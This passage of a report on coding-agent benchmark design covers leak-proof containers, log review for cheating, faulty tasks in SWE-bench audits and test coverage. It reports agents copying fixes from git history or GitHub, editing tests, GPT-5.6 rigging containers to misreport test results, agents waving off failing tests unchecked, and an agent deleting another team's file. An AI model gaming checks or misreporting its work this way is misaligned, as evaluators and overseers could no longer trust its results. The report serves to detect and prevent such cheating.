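The simplest way to keep the agent from finding the solution in the git history is to give it a new repository that contains only the snapshot. The Center for AI Safety did this for SWE-bench Pro, moving the original `.git` folder to a hidden location and putting it back only for grading. However, the answer stays inside the container, where an agent that searched the whole disk might find it. The agent also loses the project's earlier history, which developers often consult to understand old code.

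Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt Git's storage from scratch, copying in only the commits up to the snapshot. Deleting the later commits isn't enough, because Git can keep deleted data for some time.

Blocking the web takes similar care. The Center for AI Safety blocked five GitHub addresses, but answers exist elsewhere. One agent in Cursor's audit found a copy of SWE-bench on another site, including hidden tests and reference solutions. Cursor's sealed setup blocks everything except approved sites for downloading software packages. Those sites can still leak an answer, because a newer release of the project may contain the fix. BOBA-Bench avoids this by installing everything in advance and cutting off the network.

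Smaller traces can also reveal the answer. Cuadron and Gupta removed cached copies of later code and reset package records that named a future version of the project. Jain describes a task based on a bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The container included a copy of jq built after the developers had fixed the bug. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

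Designers should test the seal before using it. Cuadron and Gupta submitted 20 deliberate cheats and five legitimate variations to their grader. It gave every cheat zero and passed every legitimate variation. They also replayed the reference solutions in each container to check that sealing hadn't broken anything.

GPT-5.6 had repaired many of the containers used in an earlier version of this replay check, and an audit found that some were rigged to pass it. For example, code added to some containers reported passing tests as failures, so that the tests would seem to fail before the fix, as the benchmark requires. Cuadron and Gupta threw out 32 containers and moved the grader to a separate container.

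Finally, designers need to record exactly which container version they used. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed future commits from their containers, but Cursor had downloaded its copies before the change. Two teams can therefore run what seems to be the same benchmark while their agents have access to different solutions.

### Reading the logs as well as the scores

No attempt to block access to solutions is certain to succeed, and hidden tests can't distinguish a copied patch from an original one. Only the run's log shows where the patch came from. Artificial Analysis has a model read the full log of every passing run on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A run scores zero if the agent edited the tests, copied the reference solution, or got the answer from outside. Agents may still install packages and read documentation. An agent also keeps its score if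 it searches for the solution, finds nothing, and then works out the answer itself.

Giving copied work a zero makes sense for the pass rate, but it would distort a calibration score. Suppose an agent copies the reference solution and states 95% confidence that its patch will pass. The patch does pass, so counting the run as a failure would make the agent look overconfident. It's better to leave such runs out of the calibration and self-correction results and to report how many were excluded.

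Reviewers can make mistakes too. Cursor hid each run's pass or fail result from its reviewing model so that the result couldn't influence the verdict. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both people and models can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The software can't catch cheats that nobody planned for, but designers could use the planted opportunities to estimate how many cases their log reviewers miss.

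Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% on ordinary tasks for the 20 models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The rates cover more than copied answers. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates therefore can't predict how often a model would copy a fix from a project's history, but they suggest that the same loophole could help some models much more than others.

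Instructions and earlier examples also affect how often agents cheat. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Benchmark designers should therefore publish the exact instructions they give agents and start every run in a container with nothing left over from earlier attempts.

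## Checking that task descriptions and tests agree

Even a task that no model has seen can give a wrong result if its description and hidden tests disagree. Tests that check for behavior the description doesn't require can fail a correct patch, and tests that omit required behavior can pass an incomplete one. Either error also distorts the benchmark's other measurements. If an agent states 90% confidence in a correct patch and a faulty test rejects it, the agent looks overconfident and the benchmark wrongly records a silent miss.

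### Four kinds of faulty task

OpenAI sorts the faults it found in SWE-bench Pro into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions.

Overly strict tests enforce a detail of the reference solution that the description leaves open. Task pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The agent has to make pyreverse read type hints, which declare the types of values in Python code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, and one of the test files imports that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name still fails, because the import error stops the whole test file from running.

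Underspecified descriptions omit behaviour that the tests check. Task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that finds every x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description reports only that the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the developers' pull request fixed three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

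Low-coverage tests leave part of the request unchecked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a new cache layer (temporary storage that saves repeated work) in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The tests cover only error cases, so a patch passes even if its storage function does nothing and its retrieval function always returns "not found".

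Misleading descriptions point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces one such SWE-bench Pro task to Open Library. The agent must convert table-of-contents entries to text. The description specifies the format down to individual characters, and its examples put one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the description fails.

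### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

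The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI selected, not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct work are most likely to turn up among such tasks.

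The true share could be higher than 16.4%, because this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Overly strict tests are probably rarer there, since o3 passed those tasks consistently. But low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, so an audit limited to failures will tend to miss them.

Two later studies covered all 500 tasks. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared each bug report with the pull request its tests came from and found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). They counted some problems that OpenAI didn't, such as fixes that the developers later had to correct, but they recorded only one task in which the tests require exact wording that the description doesn't give. Of the 34 tasks that no agent on the public leaderboard had solved, 14 had a mismatch.

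*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. Each judge read a task's description and tests, but not its reference solution. It then assessed whether the tests would accept every correct patch that competent developers might write from the description without seeing the tests or the original fix. For 117 tasks (23%), both judges concluded that the tests would reject some correct patches.

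Aggarwal and Hu also measured how often the judges make mistakes. The pair of judges flagged 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict, and 4 of 94 tasks that human reviewers had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved. These were clear cases, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng and colleagues say that a professional engineer had already reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Pro, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. But after the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too.

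An automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

- In the agent-assisted review, several AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run tests and read nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review confirmed 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
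- In the human review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed a judgment from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 faulty tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the two results as "~30%". The reviews also disagreed about what was wrong. Where the agent-assisted review had assigned fault types, the engineers' labels overlapped with them in 74% of cases. The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%.

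Neither count comes with an error rate. The engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks, so the 445 that the filter passed may still include faulty ones. For the same reason, the audit can't show how often five engineers would also find fault with an ordinary task. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI didn't publish its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the disputed ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which it had made five months earlier. It named no replacement and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the benchmark dropped. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests and between 64 and 84 on the other benchmarks.

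Independent checks support the finding, though not the exact figure. One developer audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range excludes low-coverage tests, which don't make a task unsolvable. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 258 of the public tasks (35%), but nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly flag a sound task on this benchmark.

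### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI doesn't seem to have answered the audit directly, and its page for the benchmark didn't mention the audit as of October 2026. That month, however, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a repaired public set. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

The 480 changed tasks are 66% of the original set, but for 247 of them the main problem was in the grading software or the container rather than a disagreement between description and tests. The team attributed 141 to requirements that the description didn't state, 34 to insufficient tests and 15 to contradictions between description and tests. These three groups total 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

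| Audit | Benchmark | Faulty tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 138 often-failed tasks | Verified | 82 | 16% |
| Wang, Xu and He | Verified | 68 | 14% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | Pro, public | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Pro, public | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro, public | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, disagreements only | Pro, public | 190 | 26% |

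Dan and colleagues repaired descriptions but never changed a test to match one. If the reference solution adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the new description has to state the behaviour without revealing how the developers implemented it. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required an application whose name couldn't be read to appear as "Sample", but agents following the original description reported "Sample.app". Every run on the original version failed. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems tested on the new version passed.

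The alternative is to loosen the test. Aggarwal and Hu had a model do this, and one of its new tests accepted any absolute file path that contained the word "pylint", including wrong ones. Editing the description avoids that risk, but it can reveal edge cases, as in the Google Books task. Stating an arbitrary detail, such as a name or the wording of a message, does little harm, but a detail that a careful developer could work out from the request is better left unstated.

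Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired set, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Memorisation may explain some of these high scores, because the fixes were public before these models came out, and the more explicit descriptions may also have helped. Because Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks, the set now offers little material for studying self-correction or calibration at the frontier. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

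Replacing SWE-bench Pro with a newer benchmark doesn't guarantee better task descriptions. Artificial Analysis replaced it with DeepSWE, but *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, classes 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions (25.7%) as underspecified. This is less serious than it sounds, because the official tests don't necessarily check the missing requirements. But anyone who adds stricter tests could start failing agents for details they had no way of knowing.

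### What faulty tasks do to a score

Suppose that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are faulty. An agent that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points from faulty tasks. The minimum depends on whose count of faulty tasks is right:

| Share of tasks that are faulty | Points available from sound tasks | Minimum points from faulty tasks | Minimum share of faulty tasks passed |
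|---|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agent-assisted review) | 72.6 | 7.7 | 28% |
| 30% (OpenAI's summary) | 70.0 | 10.3 | 34% |
| 34.1% (five engineers per task) | 65.9 | 14.4 | 42% |

These are minimums because no agent is likely to solve every sound task. If the agent solved 90% of the sound tasks, it would get 63 points from them and need 17.3 from the faulty ones, so it would have to pass more than half of the faulty tasks.

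Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, since they let incomplete patches through, but not all of them. Tasks with mainly this fault can account for at most 9.4 of the 14.4 points by the engineers' count, and at most 4.1 of the 7.7 by the agent-assisted count. The rest, at least 5 points by the first count and 3.6 by the second, comes from tasks with other faults, most of which should make a correct patch fail.

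An agent can pass those tasks by guessing correctly. If a test accepts only one of several reasonable choices, an agent that follows the project's conventions will sometimes make the same choice as the developers. The 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, compared with 88% of the others.

An agent can also already know the missing detail, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, or look it up. Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. Losing the other 114 lowers its score by 15.6 points, which is more than any of the minimums in the table. It's unclear how many of the 114 tasks were faulty, or whether the model that scored 80.3% had similar access.

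In general, if b is the share of faulty tasks, p the pass rate on sound tasks and q the pass rate on faulty ones, then:

score = (1 − b) × p + b × q

When b, the share of faulty tasks, is 30%, an agent that scores 80.3% could have a pass rate on sound tasks anywhere from 72%, if it passed every faulty task, to 100%, if it passed about a third of them. Faulty tasks can also reverse a ranking. An agent that solves 90% of sound tasks and 30% of faulty ones scores 72%. One that solves 80% of sound tasks and 70% of faulty ones scores 77% and ranks higher, perhaps only because it has memorized more of the developers' code.

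Aggarwal and Hu estimated how often patches fail because the tests are too strict. They took 2,186 patches that leading agents had submitted for flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then revised the tests, loosening requirements that the task descriptions left open. The revised tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the reference solution. Of these patches, 61% passed the revised tests.

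More patches will pass weaker tests even if the original tests were sound. As a control, the model also loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the rejected patches for those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a sample and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches missed a related case that the original test was right to check. So some of the 61% are probably wrong too. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 submissions would change rank.

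### An audit that a small team can run

A few engineers can check a benchmark of about 200 tasks by having models read the tasks first and reviewing only the doubtful cases themselves.

1. Run the tests on the unchanged code and on the reference solution, several times each. The unchanged code should always fail and the reference solution should always pass. Remove or repair any task whose result varies.

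2. Have two models from different companies read every description and its tests, without the reference solution. Ask them to list everything the tests require and to mark each item as stated, settled by convention or left open. For each open item, they should describe a correct patch that would fail. Aggarwal and Hu publish a prompt for this. Flag a task when both models object, because GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Then ask the reverse question, which is what the description requests that no test checks. The cost is small. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks with language models for less than $15.

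3. Run at least two strong agents on every task and read their failures alongside the test output. Some faults show up only when an agent writes a reasonable patch and the tests reject it. In Dan and colleagues' audit, this step flagged 54 tasks, and a comparison of the written materials had missed 39 of them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, likewise found more major faults when their auditing agent could read the logs of past runs.

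4. Give two engineers every flagged task, mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, and don't tell them which are which. They should write down their verdicts before seeing the models' reasons or each other's. The sample provides the error rate that OpenAI's audit lacked. Suppose the models flag 60 of 200 tasks and the engineers confirm 45. If they also find faults in 4 of 40 unflagged tasks, then about 14 of the 140 unflagged tasks are probably faulty, for a total of 59. With a sample this small, the 14 could plausibly be anything from 6 to 32.

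5. Repair the description if it lacks an arbitrary detail or contradicts a sound test. If the test itself is wrong or too strict, drop the task, or loosen the test and confirm that it still rejects plausible wrong patches. Drop tasks with weak tests too, unless the team has time to write better ones.

6. Ask an engineer who has seen neither the original task nor the reference solution to solve each repaired task from its new description. Keep the task only if that solution passes. Dan and colleagues checked their repaired descriptions this way. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task, so the 100 tasks in step 4 might take around 200 hours.

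7. Publish each task's labels, including the ones on which the engineers disagreed, and give the repaired benchmark a new version number. As with tasks that models may have memorised, report every score with and without the disputed ones.

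## Measuring edge-case coverage

To discard tasks with faulty tests, as Dan and colleagues did, a designer first has to find the weak tests by measuring how much unusual behaviour each set of tests checks. The same measures apply to a task's hidden tests and to the agent's own tests. The hidden tests should reject incomplete patches, or silent misses will count as successes. The agent's own tests should expose its mistakes while it can still repair them. A benchmark needs to score the two sets separately, because an agent can test its work well on a task whose hidden tests are poor.

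### Four ways to measure a set of tests

Suppose a shop ships orders of $50 or more for free. Smaller orders cost $5, plus $1 for each kilogram above 10. All totals and weights are whole numbers.

```python
def shipping_fee(total, weight):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    fee = 5
    if weight > 10:
        fee = 5 + (weight - 10)
    return fee
```

The function has three tests. An $80 order weighing 3 kg should ship free, a $20 order weighing 3 kg should cost $5 to ship, and a $20 order weighing 12 kg should cost $7 to ship.

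**Line coverage** is the share of lines that the tests run, and **branch coverage** is the share of outcomes they reach at the code's decision points. Both are 100% here, because the tests run every line and each `if` comes out both true and false. But no test tries an order of exactly $50. If a programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, a customer with a $50 order would pay for shipping and all three tests would still pass. A test can also run a line without checking the result. High coverage therefore proves little, but low coverage is a useful warning because tests can't check code they never run.

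**Mutation score** is the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests reject. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or 50 with 49, and runs the tests on each altered version. Suppose it makes 40 versions of the shipping function and the tests reject 26, or 65%. Five of the 14 versions that pass behave identically to the original, so this score understates how well the tests catch errors. One of the five replaces `weight > 10` with `weight >= 10`. At exactly 10 kg, this version adds a surcharge of zero, so the fee is still $5 and no test can detect the change. Without those five, the score is 26 of 35, or 74%, and the other nine versions that pass reveal gaps in the tests.

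No tool can recognise every altered version that behaves the same as the original, so the doubtful ones have to be judged separately. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) had three language models vote on each altered patch, and the verdicts matched human labels on 98 of 100 samples. A mutation score also depends on which mistakes the tool plants. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) found gaps in the tests of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks by altering the reference solutions with 32 standard kinds of small edit, and in the tests of 380 tasks by asking a language model for plausible but wrong fixes.

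**Differential testing** runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If one of them is the reference solution, nobody has to work out the expected answers by hand. Comparing fees for every total from $0 to $100 would expose the $50 mistake. But if the reference solution itself contained the mistake, a correct patch would look wrong. Some differences don't matter. Given a negative weight, one program might charge $5 and another might raise an error, and the shop's rule allows either.

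*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* applied this method to patches that had passed the hidden tests. On average, 82.7% of the patches it marked as suspicious would also have passed all of the project's developer tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, stress that a difference from the reference solution isn't necessarily an error, so someone still has to compare the patch's behaviour with what the task requires.

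**Property-based testing** starts from a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a violation. Choosing a strong enough rule is difficult. "For a given weight, a larger order never costs more to ship" is true of both the correct shipping function and the faulty version. "Every order of at least $50 ships free" would catch the mistake, but only if the tool tries exactly $50. A hundred random totals between $1 and $10,000 would include $50 about 1% of the time.

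*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka and Tanaka, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary tests that use hand-picked inputs, on 16 short programming problems, with Claude writing both. The property-based tests were good at finding slow code and edge cases that require a wide search, while the ordinary tests were good at checking specific boundaries. The sample is small, but the result suggests using both. A failed property-based test can be a false alarm, because the property itself may be wrong. The agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), which writes such tests for Python packages, has to rule this out before it reports a bug.

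### Do the hidden tests reject incomplete patches?

Researchers usually measure edge-case coverage by adding tests to an existing benchmark and rerunning patches that had passed. EvalPlus, a 2023 study, gave the short exercises in HumanEval about 80 times as many tests and added tests to MBPP. Li and colleagues report that pass rates fell by 15 to 20% as a result.

*UTBoost* (2025) applied the idea to SWE-bench, using a language model to write the extra tests. These tests rejected 28.4% of the passing patches it checked on SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The figures cover only the tasks whose original tests it had found insufficient (23 in Lite and 26 in Verified), so the rate across either whole benchmark would be lower.

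Newer studies begin by altering the reference solution. If a wrong version passes the hidden tests, the tests have missed the error, and a language model can write a new test to catch it. Li and colleagues found at least one altered version that passed the tests for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77%). Some of these versions may behave the same as the reference solution, since a model did much of the screening for identical behaviour. They obtained usable new tests for 211 tasks.

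One of those tasks changes the output format of Django's `escape()` function, which converts special characters in text so that they display safely on a web page. The reference solution also updates `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links and has to reverse that conversion. One agent updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the hidden tests never ran `urlize()`. The patch fails the new test, which runs the two functions together.

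Li and colleagues also examined why wrong versions passed the tests in a sample of 77 tasks. In 56% of the tasks, the tests covered too few kinds of input. In 19%, they skipped a path through the code that the fix had changed, and in 17% they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. In the remaining 8%, they ran only in a clean environment, for example with no database password already set.

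Yu and colleagues added tests in stages to check patches from 30 leading agents. On 190 tasks, at least one previously passing patch failed after the initial round of new tests. Adding tests to run uncovered lines raised the number of such tasks to 198, and adding tests aimed at wrong patches that still passed raised it to 251. Coverage alone is therefore a poor criterion for deciding when to stop adding tests. The process cost about $2.50 per task.

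| Study | Previously passing patches checked on SWE-bench Verified | Rejected by the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 584, all from 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850, from 10 agents | 329 (8.5%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) |

None of these studies gives a true corrected score. One submission from the coding agent TRAE originally scored 78.8%, but it scores 72.4% with Li and colleagues' tests and 62.2% with Yu and colleagues' tests. When Li and colleagues reran UTBoost on their ten agents, it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which their own tests had also rejected. Each method evidently accepts many patches that another would reject, and some rejections may be unfair.

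Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. OpenAI's two reviews identified low coverage as the main fault in fewer than 10% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. But tests added by Yu and colleagues rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 97 of 150 tasks (65%). Their sample included only tasks that some agent had solved, and rejecting a single patch is a much lower threshold than judging a task broken.

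### How added tests become too strict

A language model that writes tests with the reference solution in view can write tests that treat the developers' choices as requirements. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns pytest, a Python testing tool that crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The developers' fix shortens the displayed text to 42 characters. One of Yu and colleagues' generated tests required at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a patch that stopped the crash but displayed longer text.

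Yu and colleagues inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks, found this kind of fault in 53, and corrected them. They call this a 10.6% false-negative rate, but the figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests and doesn't show how many correct patches those tests had rejected. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15% of the total, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the repaired tests.

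Li and colleagues filtered the candidate tests automatically. They rewrote each reference solution without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or changing the type of loop, and discarded any candidate test that failed on a rewritten version. They then used a language model to look for remaining tests that depended on how the developers had written the fix. Together these steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. Two authors then read 66 of the patches that the surviving tests had rejected and judged all of them invalid except one, which was ambiguous.

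Running the tests on a rewritten reference solution can miss a test that rejects a different approach, because the rewrite keeps the same basic design. It is better to run them on correct patches from several agents or engineers. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' code, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

### Listing edge cases from the specification

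The reference solution is a tempting source of edge cases, because every `if` in it suggests one. But it omits whatever its developers overlooked, and it doesn't separate requirements from arbitrary choices. It's safer to have someone who hasn't seen the solution write the list from the task description:

1. For every limit, include the value at the limit and the nearest values on either side.
2. Include empty, missing and invalid inputs wherever the description or the project's conventions settle what should happen.
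3. Combine rules that can apply at the same time.
4. Follow the result into any other code that uses it, as with `escape()` and `urlize()`, and repeat the operation after something has changed.
5. Beside each case, write the expected result and the sentence or convention that justifies it. Leave out any case that has no justification.

The designer can then run the reference solution on the list. If the solution fails a case, a person has to decide from the description whether the list or the solution is wrong. If models help write the list, they should differ from the models under test. Wu and colleagues warn that a generated test can share the misreading that produced a faulty patch.

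To score a set of tests against the list, the designer makes one altered program for each case that gets that case wrong and as little else as possible. Edge-case coverage is the share of these programs that the tests reject. For the shipping rule, the list might start with three cases:

| Case | Correct fee | Altered program |
|---|---|---|
| $50 order, 3 kg | $0 | Offers free shipping only above $50 |
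| $49 order, 3 kg | $5 | Offers free shipping from $49 |
| $80 order, 12 kg | $0 | Adds the weight surcharge to free orders |

All of these programs pass the three original tests. The tests have 100% line and branch coverage, but their edge-case coverage is 0 out of 3. Adding a test for each of the three edge cases would cover them. A test that expected an error for a negative weight would be too strict, because the shop's rule doesn't mention negative weights.

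*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) provides a similar measure for 165 open-source applications. Each application has a detailed specification and an average of 74 altered versions, each of which breaks a single requirement. The existing reference tests reject every altered version, so each one behaves differently from the original and a perfect score is possible. In 73% of cases, exactly one reference test rejects the altered version, which shows that most of the planted faults are narrow. A coding agent wrote the specifications from the reference tests, so they aren't fully independent and can inherit the tests' mistakes.

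### Do an agent's own tests catch its mistakes?

The *FeatureArc* benchmark had ten agents build features in stages and never showed them the hidden test results. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Right after a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%.

| Previous stage | Hidden pass rate, all stages | Hidden pass rate, stages where the agent's own tests passed |
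|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The agents were extending code that was already faulty, which lowered the pass rate for all stages, so the drop to 24.5% doesn't mean that they wrote worse tests. In both rows, the pass rate for stages where the agent's tests passed is only one or two percentage points higher than the rate for all stages.

Agents also disregarded failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

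Wider coverage helped only a little. When an agent's tests touched every requirement in the specification, the stage still failed the hidden tests 45% of the time. A test can address the right requirement but expect the wrong answer. *FeatureArc* reports that its first author examined 60 such failures in which the agent's own tests had passed and the preceding stage had not failed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour the agent got wrong.

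Other benchmarks make test writing the whole task. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, include a test-writing track of 90 tasks for Scale AI. The agent gets a general description of some behaviour that lacks tests, writes the tests and lists them. It has to pass three checks:

- A language model confirms that the list describes the tests accurately.
- The tests pass on the working code and fail after the relevant code has been replaced with a stub that does nothing useful.
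- A language model finds that the tests cover every required case in a rubric written by engineers.

In the results from May 2026, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored highest, at 44.4%. Many tests had weak assertions, the statements that compare the program's result with the expected one. One task used paperless-ngx, a document manager, and replaced its function for processing email with the single line `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test used messages that the program had already seen. For those, the correct result is 0 and nothing in the mailbox changes, so the test also passed on the broken code. The reference tests used cases in which the function has to mark, move or delete a message.

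If the shipping function were replaced with a stub that always returned 0, a test of an ordinary $20 order would catch it, so an agent could pass this check without testing any boundary. Only the rubric covers edge cases, and models passed it 10 to 15 points less often than they passed the stub check. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) adds that models which wrote more tests tended to fail the stub check more often. That may partly reflect the scoring, which penalises irrelevant tests, but the number of tests is still a poor substitute for measuring what they catch.

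TestSuiteBench's narrower faults are a better test of edge cases. Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, 55.5%, although 96.1% of its tests were valid, meaning that they passed on the correct program. The applications it built from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. Its main weakness was therefore choosing what to test. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the finished program to experiment with raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. In one case, the specification allowed a search command to take several files, and the altered program ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault.

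Agents' tests can also be too strict. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) ran agents' tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, using the official tests to decide which patches were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. They reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on just 9.2% of tasks, the best result of the 12 agents. This standard is hard to meet because a task has about 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict fails the task.

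Even these verdicts need checking. In a task about the web server Caddy, Sol's test required an error when a certain setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. It also accepted a patch that the official tests reject for putting network addresses in a different order. The task description doesn't mention the error or the order. Requiring the error was too strict, but ignoring the order was arguably reasonable, and the official tests may be wrong to check it.

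A benchmark that scores agents' tests should report both how many wrong patches they reject and how many correct ones they accept, because a test that always fails would get a perfect score on the first measure. The harness also needs to save the tests and the last result the agent saw before the agent cleans up its workspace. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent lacked a test for its mistake or ignored one that had failed.

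## Giving the agent errors to find

A self-correction test needs work that contains an error, and strong agents make few errors. Claude Opus 5, for example, had only four failures on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Designers have to decide where else to get errors and how much to tell the agent about them.

### Four sources of errors

| Source of the error | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
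| The agent's own first attempt | The mistake is really the agent's own | Each agent faces different errors, and strong agents make few |
| A bug that the designer plants | Every agent faces the same error, in a known place | It may not resemble the mistakes agents make |
| Another agent's unfinished work | The errors are realistic and the same for everyone | An agent may treat a stranger's work differently from its own |
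| A long chain of requests | Mistakes pile up as they would in a real project | Runs are expensive, and later failures have several possible causes |

The most direct approach is to have the agent revise its own first attempt, but a poor setup can make revision look more useful than it is. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined an experiment in which a model wrote text under a set of constraints and then revised it. The revision instructions were more informative than the first-draft instructions, and revising raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the extra detail into the first-draft instructions, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revising them lowered the score to 75.1. An agent should therefore have the same instructions and tools for its first attempt as for its revision.

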